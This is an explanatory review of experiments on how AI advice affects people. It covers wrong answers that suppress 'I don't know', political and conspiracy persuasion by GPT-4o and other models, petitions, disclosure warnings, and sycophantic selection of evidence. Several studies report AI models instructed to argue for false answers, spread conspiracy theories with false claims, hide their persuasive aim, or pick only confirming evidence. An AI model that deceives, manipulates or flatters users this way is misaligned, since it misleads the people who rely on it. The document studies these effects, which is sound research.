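Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. They also made people much better at the puzzles without the chatbot, so a wrong answer could lower their accuracy further. Compared with working alone, a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 12 points without payment and feedback and by 19 points with them. Each participant attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between these losses could be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the loss. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of learning the right answers.

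### Film questions and "I don't know"

Participants in the puzzle experiments had no "I don't know" option. In everyday life, people can suspend judgment, which protects them from acting on a bad guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants that tested whether access to an AI makes people less willing to suspend judgment.

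All participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. The researchers chose details that are seldom described online, so a model trained on text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, suggested a boar, a crocodile or a wolf for the ship, but the right answer is a sea monster or griffin. Participants could leave an answer blank or write "I don't know", and both counted as suspending judgment.

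In Study 1a, participants could ask the model each question live. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies showed one of three stored answers to each question, chosen at random. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for suspending judgment. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

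Press accounts often combine results from different studies. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for people without the AI and the second for people with it.

| Study | Suspended judgment | Right answers | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% → 6% | Not reported | Not measured |
| 1b | 44% → 3% | Not reported | Not measured |
| 2, no money | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 29.6 → 75.9 |
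| 2, money | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 37.7 → 73.5 |
| 3, no money | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | Not measured |
| 3, money | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | Not measured |
| 4, no money | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | Not measured |
| 4, money | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | Not measured |

The most striking fall in suspended judgment, from 44% to 3%, is from Study 1b, while the rise in confidence is from Study 2. In Study 2, only 17% of answers were "I don't know" or blank even without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. According to the abstract, people with the AI were right about a third as often and nearly twice as confident. The accuracy figure holds only for the group without money, whose confidence was about two and a half times as high with the AI. The confidence figure fits the group with money, who were right about half as often with the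 AI.

People without the AI in Study 2 were well calibrated on average. Without a financial incentive, their confidence averaged 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right. People with the AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10% right.

### Confidence in a blank answer

These averages may overstate how much the AI raised confidence. Participants in Study 2 rated their confidence in their answer after every question, even when they had just written "I don't know", and the paper doesn't describe treating those ratings separately. If people who suspended judgment rated their confidence at zero, they lowered the average more in the group without the AI, where more questions were left unanswered.

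We can work out how much difference this could make. Suppose that everyone who suspended judgment gave a rating of zero. The average confidence in real answers, without money, would then be:

without the AI: 29.6 ÷ 0.827 = 36

with the AI: 75.9 ÷ 0.986 = 77

The gap falls from 46 points to 41. With money, it falls from 36 points to 27. If some people instead gave high ratings because they were certain they didn't know, the real gaps are larger than these. Either way, people with the AI were much surer of the answers they gave.

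### Paying people to be careful

Under the payment rule, answering paid off only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In Study 3, people without the AI got 27% of questions right, got 32% wrong and left the rest unanswered, losing about half a cent per question on average. People with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 6 cents per question.

Money still made people somewhat more careful with the AI. When money was at stake, they asked for the AI's answer on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In all three studies, people with the AI also got more questions right when money was at stake. Money made them suspend judgment more often in Studies 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, but not in Study 2, which explained the rule only at the start.

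Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people suspend judgment more often, but that this effect would be weaker with the AI. They found no sign of this in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, money raised suspended judgment by 9 points without the AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI may still have changed the effect of money. The margin of error in Study 3 was about 8 points either way, nearly as large as the effect, so the AI could have weakened the effect considerably without the researchers detecting it. The result also depends on how one compares the groups. In relative terms, money had a larger effect on people who had the AI. Their rate of suspended judgment more than quadrupled, from about 2% to 8%, while the rate among people without the AI rose by little more than a quarter.

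In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the rate of suspended judgment fell just as far as when people had to ask for the answer. So the fall doesn't depend on people choosing to ask. But Study 4 didn't greatly increase how much advice people saw, because participants in the Study 3 condition without money had already asked for it on 88% of the questions.

### Would a sensible person have done the same?

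According to Marcoccia and colleagues, the fall in suspended judgment can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots right about three-quarters of the time would be sensible to replace "I don't know" with the chatbot's answer and feel about 75% sure of it, which is close to the confidence participants reported (75.9).

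People with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so its advice must have led some participants to give up answers that would have been right. They may have trusted the AI over a hazy memory of the film, which is reasonable with a source they believe is usually right. A comparison group whose AI was usually right would help explain why people suspended judgment less often. If suspended judgment fell just as far in that group, the cause would be having an answer at all, and the wrongness of the advice would affect only accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

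The fall in accuracy probably overstates how much knowledge people lost, because the scoring was lenient. Coders accepted green, brown or blue for the colour of a cartoon turtle, and "a car" for the vehicle that a character drives. Someone who guessed "a car" would be marked right, but would be marked wrong if the AI persuaded her that it was a Fiat 500. Some of the right answers that people gave up because of the AI may therefore have been lucky or vague guesses. Some of the AI's stored answers were also right by this standard. One of the three for the turtle was green, and one for the football uniform was white with dark blue trim, where coders accepted "white" alone. People who copied every answer from the AI could have scored up to 11%, about what people with the AI scored when no money was at stake.

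Newer models did far better on the same questions when the researchers tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026. By the study's list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT and Gemini each got five of the six right and Claude got at least three. Someone who copied ChatGPT would have scored far higher than the 28% people scored alone. The experiments therefore show how people treat a wrong answer, but not how often a current chatbot would mislead them.

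The puzzle and film experiments also don't show how the AI's stated confidence affects people. The AI never gave its confidence as a percentage, and neither team varied how sure it sounded. It mostly asserted its answer plainly and added some supporting detail. People became more confident when they saw such an answer, but the cause could be the answer itself, its assured tone or the detail.

### Learning that the AI is wrong

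*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad AI. Psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, so the results reflect its arguments as well as its answers. In the first four discussions, the AI was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

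In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The researchers randomly decided who would learn the right answer after each discussion. The table shows how often students gave up their right answer on the fifth question.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students learned the right answers | Students did not |
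|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who were never told the right answers treated the two assistants about equally, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Telling students the right answers made them much more resistant to the assistant that was often wrong, but also easier to mislead when the one that was usually right made a rare mistake.

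Jones and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a single message giving the AI's answer without reasons. Across all conditions, 17% of students gave up their right answer after the message, compared with 42% after a conversation. Stating an answer was therefore much less persuasive than arguing for it, at least when people were already sure of a different one. In the film experiments, where most people knew little, a brief answer seems to have been enough.

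In the first experiment, the fifth question was instead one the student had been least sure about. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Regression to the mean probably explains part of the rise in confidence. But students had been finding out the right answers as they went along, and this feedback didn't keep them from becoming very sure of new answers that were right no more often than their old ones.

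### Advice with something missing

An AI's answer can also mislead by leaving something out. In the event-planning experiment, Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed important steps from ChatGPT's advice. People who received the advice included 18% of the removed steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who planned alone. Their plans were still more complete overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 44% for people who planned alone.

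The evidence is weak for the paper's claim that receiving advice also made people more confident in themselves. After planning an event, people with and without advice were equally confident in their own planning on average (p = 0.999). The claim rests on the finding that earlier confidence predicted later confidence slightly less well among people who received advice (p = 0.042). This is consistent with advice raising the confidence of people who began unsure and lowering that of people who began sure, with no overall increase.

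This is compatible with the large rises in confidence in the puzzle and film experiments, because the questions differed. Colombatto and colleagues asked people how confident they had been in planning the event and, separately, how confident they were in the AI's information. Confidence in the AI's information did rise. The other researchers asked only how confident people were in their answers. Someone who has copied an answer from a chatbot they trust can be sure it is right without feeling more confident in their own ability.

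## Randomised conversations in which the AI sets out to persuade

GPT-4.5 changed more students' answers when it argued for a wrong answer than when it only stated it, but most experiments on AI arguments use political opinions rather than exam questions. In these experiments, a participant rates her agreement with a statement, such as "The government should raise the minimum wage", chats by text with an AI that the researchers have told to argue for it, and then rates her agreement again. The researchers measure the persuasive effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group.

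*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. They involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. Conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average, and the average persuasive effect across conditions was 9.4 points.

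### What makes an AI more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions, so they could estimate how much each contributed.

| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
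| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| The same, with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The 200-word messages shifted opinions by 6 to 7 points, so conversations were about 50% more persuasive. This doesn't prove that the back-and-forth made the difference, because an AI can write far more than 200 words in seven exchanges, and people in the conversations probably also read more arguments. A static text as long as a typical conversation would have been a better comparison.

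Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same later training. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had finished training in their own ways. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers predict a slightly smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computation, though that prediction goes well beyond the models they tested. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what changed between the versions.

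The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations did not make them more persuasive.

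Personalisation had the smallest effect, though fears about AI persuasion often centre on it. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and the reasons behind them, and in some cases also trained models on details such as age, gender and party. None of these methods added more than a point to the persuasive effect.

Each AI also received one of eight instructions about how to argue. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens.

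### Do more claims persuade more people?

Hackenburg and colleagues think factual claims are the main reason for these differences. They counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure called claim density, and found that instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation across the eight instructions was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so we can't tell from these data alone how close the link is.

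Random assignment shows that instructing the AI to use facts made it more persuasive. The claims themselves may not have caused the increase, because the same instruction can also change the AI's tone, the length of its replies and the points it makes.

The instruction to use facts doesn't make every model more persuasive either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same wording in conversations about immigration and the minimum wage. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who took the AI's side by 17.1 percentage points with a plain instruction, but by only 12.7 with the instruction to use facts. Claude, Gemini and Grok models were slightly more persuasive with that instruction, and across all four there was no clear difference. These results would be evidence against claim density as a cause of persuasion only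 if GPT-4.1 had made more claims and still persuaded fewer people.

### A contest with debaters and canvassers

If an AI persuades by producing many claims quickly, a skilled person should be able to match an AI that has to write at human speed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

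| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a £1,000 top prize. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they made 54% more claims but were only about 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

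The researchers also tested the AI with shorter, slower replies. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the AI had to roughly match the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points).

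This is the best experimental evidence on why AI wins these contests. It shows that the AI needs its length and speed to beat good debaters, but the researchers restricted both together, so we can't tell which matters more. The restriction also cut claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell by 6 or 7. They also found the restricted AI more humanlike. These results fit the explanation that the AI persuades by supplying information, although participants also enjoyed the conversation less.

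The rest of the evidence for claim density is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between unrestricted AI and people was no longer significant. But 13 groups is a small sample, and the unrestricted AIs wrote more and answered faster as well as making more claims, so any of these differences could help explain why they persuaded more people.

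The tie itself doesn't fit the explanation perfectly. The debaters' 54% increase came to about 1.6 claims, which lets us work out roughly how many they made:

before coaching: 1.6 ÷ 0.54 = about 3 claims

after coaching: 3 + 1.6 = about 4.6 claims

The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. If persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the researchers' analysis assumes, a line drawn from the uncoached debaters to the unrestricted AI would put the slowed-down AI nearly 2 points ahead of the coached debaters. The margin of error just about rules that out. Perhaps each claim is more persuasive when a person makes it than when an AI does. When the researchers included the slowed-down AI in their adjusted comparison, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though that could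 be chance. A better test would keep the length and speed of the AI's replies the same and vary only the number of claims.

Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for both did not reduce its advantage. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies how sure the AI sounds.

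The contest also favoured the AI because it took place in text, while debaters normally speak and canvassers meet people in person. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped people from using prepared paragraphs. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, whereas much real persuasion comes from friends, doctors or colleagues.

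### More persuasion, less accuracy

In the 707-issue experiments, an AI with web search rated 81% of the persuading AIs' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the claims were less accurate where the AIs were more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

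Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That works out to roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one in the average condition.

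| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.8 |

Someone who talked to the most persuasive AI would read over three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones, and probably couldn't tell them apart. In the contest with debaters, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (correlation 0.05).

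It is less clear whether the false claims help an AI persuade people or are just a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims help.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Lies matter more when the AI is arguing for a false conclusion. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) showed that a short conversation with an AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI could strengthen such beliefs just as well.

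Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. They judged 91% of the theories to be false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
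| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the AI was free to lie, it was not clearly more persuasive on average when arguing against a conspiracy theory than when arguing for one, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. People also found the AI more informative when it argued for the theory. However, very large changes in belief were more common when it argued against the theory. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory the AI argued against, while 7% moved that far towards one it argued for.

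There was no control group, so these changes are relative to people's own earlier ratings. This is unlikely to distort the results much, because earlier experiments found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

Telling the AI to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about 60% but barely affected its ability to argue against them. The number of claims alone can't easily explain this, because the AI made 12.6 checkable claims about the theory per conversation without the instruction and 12.0 with it, averaged over both directions. But when it argued for a theory, the share of false claims fell from 23% to 6%. An honest advocate can find plenty of true facts to support most political positions, but far fewer to support the claim that the moon landing was faked. The instruction may also have weakened the AI's case by making it argue less wholeheartedly.

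Straight after arguing for a conspiracy theory, the AI told participants that it had misled them and rebutted its own false claims. Belief fell by 15 to 19 points, to slightly below its level before the first conversation. In everyday life, the source of a false claim seldom admits to misleading someone and fully corrects the claim within minutes. Costello and colleagues also found that a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

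An AI can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory even when there are few facts to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who believed conspiracy theories about the event talked with an AI that argued against them, read a list of known facts, or chatted with an AI about something else. The debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with the list of facts.

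After the assassination attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The AI relied less on facts and logic than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked people to reflect and pointed them towards reliable sources. The researchers didn't vary these strategies, so we don't know which of them worked, but the effect didn't require much evidence about the event.

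### How long the changes last

Much of the change in political opinions fades. In the 707-issue experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people rate their opinions again 5 to 10 months after the contest between AI and human persuaders.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
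| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be chance) |

After ten months, about 15% of the AI's effect remained. The researchers had not planned this follow-up in advance, and the people who came back may differ from those who didn't, although adjusting for this did not remove the AI's advantage over human persuaders. Even a small effect after ten months is some evidence that beliefs changed, because people who had only given the answer they thought the researchers wanted would have little reason to repeat it so much later.

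Evidence is mixed on whether debunking one conspiracy theory protects people against the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested another gunman. People who had earlier talked with the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues asked about a shooting at a church in Michigan and found no clear effect on conspiracy beliefs about it. General conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower than in the control groups, a barely statistically significant difference.

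All these follow-ups tracked people who had one or a few conversations with a persuasive AI. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might be swayed again before the earlier effect fades, or might get used to its arguments and stop being swayed by them. No one has tested which of these happens over months of use.

### Votes, petitions and donations

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues used 12 models to talk with voters in three elections and found that the conversations shifted voters' preferences between candidates. Changes in ratings matter most if people act on them. A preference between candidates is closer to a vote than an opinion about housing policy is, though people may not vote accordingly. As Chen and colleagues note, the study compared AI with campaign advertising only indirectly, using estimates from earlier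 research on ads.

Chen and colleagues directly compared a conversation with an AI to a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. The conversation raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. The conversations took much longer than the video, and people scroll past many ads without watching them, so the comparison doesn't show which would win more votes for the same money.

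The best evidence on whether AI persuasion changes what people do comes from petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AIs ask people in the UK to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

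However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. The instruction to provide facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

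These results do not rule out a link between attitude change and action. With only 15 conditions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is wider for the eight strategies. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation harder to detect. And comparing conditions can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

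A further analysis may explain the mismatch. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose most among those who already did. Supporters may only need someone to ask them to sign and show them where, rather than another argument for animal welfare. If so, experiments that measure only opinions will miss much of what an AI can do for a campaign, and campaigners can't use them to choose an AI.

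In the last of the experiments with human persuaders, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective compares these increases, not the total donations, which include what people would have given anyway. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

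### Paid participants and no opponent

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part, which included talking with an AI. Participants in the 707-issue experiments could stop after two exchanges without losing money but continued for seven on average, so many of them must have found the conversation interesting enough. However, they had already set aside the time and agreed to answer questions. In the preprint of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey. A 10-point persuasive effect would be of little use to a campaign if almost everyone ended the conversation early.

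Participants also heard only one side. Outside an experiment, a voter whom an AI persuades may later see a rival party's leaflet or argue with her brother. The correction in the conspiracy experiments, in which the source admitted its own lies, came closest to a rival message, and it removed the whole effect. A political opponent would be less convincing than such an admission, but even a partial reply could shrink effects that look large when nobody responds. If both sides used equally persuasive AIs, their effects might largely cancel out.

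### Warning people beforehand

People might also resist better if they knew the AI was trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that developers or users can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate people and that chatbots may present information selectively. Participants then discussed a political topic with an AI that usually argued against their view.

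The paper's main finding is that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%. However, the average reduction was 2.1 points, and people without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, which would make the reduction closer to a quarter. This comparison is only a rough check because the two averages weight the experiments differently, but it makes the 48% figure less certain. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

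Merely telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to help. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a prominent label of this kind on 1,500 UK adults, using issues on which earlier AIs had been especially persuasive.

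| What participants saw | Average shift towards the AI's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the AI's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label added almost no information, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Seeing the AI's aim and instructions halved the shift. Participants who saw them wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label, so the disclosure didn't work by putting people off the conversation. They also rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable. The disclosure included the instruction to hide the persuasive aim, so some of the effect may come from learning that the AI was being deceptive.

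A warning to shoppers was less successful. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered participants towards certain products. Some participants learned beforehand that it would do this, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted products. Of this group, 55.5% chose a promoted product, compared with about 61% of those who had no warning, a difference that could be due to chance. People are used to "Sponsored" labels and may no longer react to them. The same could happen with political warnings once they appear above every conversation.

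None of these experiments shows that warnings make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If warned people discount whatever a persuasive AI writes, a warning would also make an AI's accurate arguments against a conspiracy theory less convincing. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is mildly reassuring, but they tested only political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

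A campaign that wants to mislead voters is also unlikely to publish its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. A general warning doesn't depend on the campaign's honesty, and it may work nearly as well. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, a general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for a warning that also revealed which side the AI would take.

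## Experiments in which the AI agrees with the user or slants its help

An AI can make someone surer of what she already thinks without trying to persuade her. Sycophancy can work through the choice of evidence as well as through praise. Suppose a woman suspects that coffee is giving her headaches and asks a chatbot about it. If the chatbot explains how caffeine can cause headaches but leaves out that it also relieves some of them, she will come away more convinced that coffee is the cause, even though every fact she read was true.

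In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that evidence selected by an AI can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, if she doesn't know that the AI is selecting it.

### How true examples mislead a careful reasoner

The argument builds on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sequences. The rule was just "increasing numbers". Someone who suspected "even numbers rising by two" would typically try 8-10-12, which fits both rules and so couldn't show which was right. Trying a sequence like 3-10-11 would have shown that their guess was wrong, but people rarely tested sequences that broke their own rule.

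In Batista and Griffiths' version, the hidden rule is that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot supplies the sequences. In a simplified example that uses only the even numbers from 2 to 20, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences, and eight of them rise by two each time, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. A player thinks there is a 70% chance that the rule is "rising by two" and a 30% chance that it is "any three even numbers". The chatbot then shows her 8-10-12.

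If the chatbot drew sequences at random from those that follow the rule, it would show this one 1 time in 8 under her rule and 1 time in 1,000 under the other. By Bayes' rule:

how sure she becomes of "rising by two" = (0.70 × 1/8) ÷ (0.70 × 1/8 + 0.30 × 1/1,000) = 99.7%

But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fits her guess, she would have seen a similar sequence whichever rule was true, so she should still be 70% sure. A random sequence would have been far more useful, because 992 of the 1,000 don't rise by two, and any of those would have shown her that she was wrong.

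Suppose that 1,000 players start with the same beliefs, and that 700 of them state the narrow rule and 300 the true one. The chatbot shows each player a sequence that fits the rule she stated. The 700 become almost certain of the narrow rule, which is wrong, and nearly all of the 300 see a sequence that rules it out. Almost everybody is now sure, but the share who are right is still about 30%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, the average probability such players give to each rule does not change, while individual players grow more and more certain.

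The player's only mistake is to treat the sequences as a fair sample, so none of this requires wishful thinking. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model of an ideal reasoner. In that model, the AI's approval leads the user to a bolder version of her idea, and the AI then approves that too.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to test the prediction on 557 people. Participants saw the number sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then showed them two more sequences, and after each one they guessed again and rated the new guess the same way. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots that chose the sequences in different ways.

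| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Showed sequences that broke the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction on sequences | 11.8% | At most +9.5 points |
| Showed sequences that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the game with no special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

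People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people with the unmodified chatbot, but they lost the most confidence. This loss was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of them still had the wrong rule. Among participants who never found the correct rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points if the chatbot showed sequences that fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 points if it showed sequences that did not fit.

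Random sequences worked better than sequences chosen to prove people wrong, possibly because a chosen sequence can rule out one wrong rule but still fit another. One of the researchers' chosen sequences, 2-8-14, rules out "rising by two" but fits "rising by equal steps", so a player can swap the first rule for the second. A random sequence such as 18-4-10 would break both rules.

The results for confidence are much stronger than those for discovery. The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that people find the rule less often when shown sequences that fit their guess than when shown sequences that break it. About 16% of the people shown random sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. Even if we count the missing sixth of the random group as failures,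 about 25% of the group found the rule.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that an unmodified chatbot affects people much as one instructed to confirm their guesses does. Their statistical test allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, a wide margin when the rates are 8.4% and 5.9%. The unmodified chatbot's choices may also have had causes other than agreeableness. After 2-4-6, a program that has learned to continue text in likely ways might well produce 8-10-12 whatever the user believed. The researchers mention this possibility, along with training on users' ratings.

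The experiment had no group without an AI, so "suppressed discovery" in the paper's abstract means that people did worse than with a fair sample of evidence. They may have done no worse than they would have alone, because someone who had seen only 2-4-6 would have had little chance of finding the rule.

### Quarrels and political opinions

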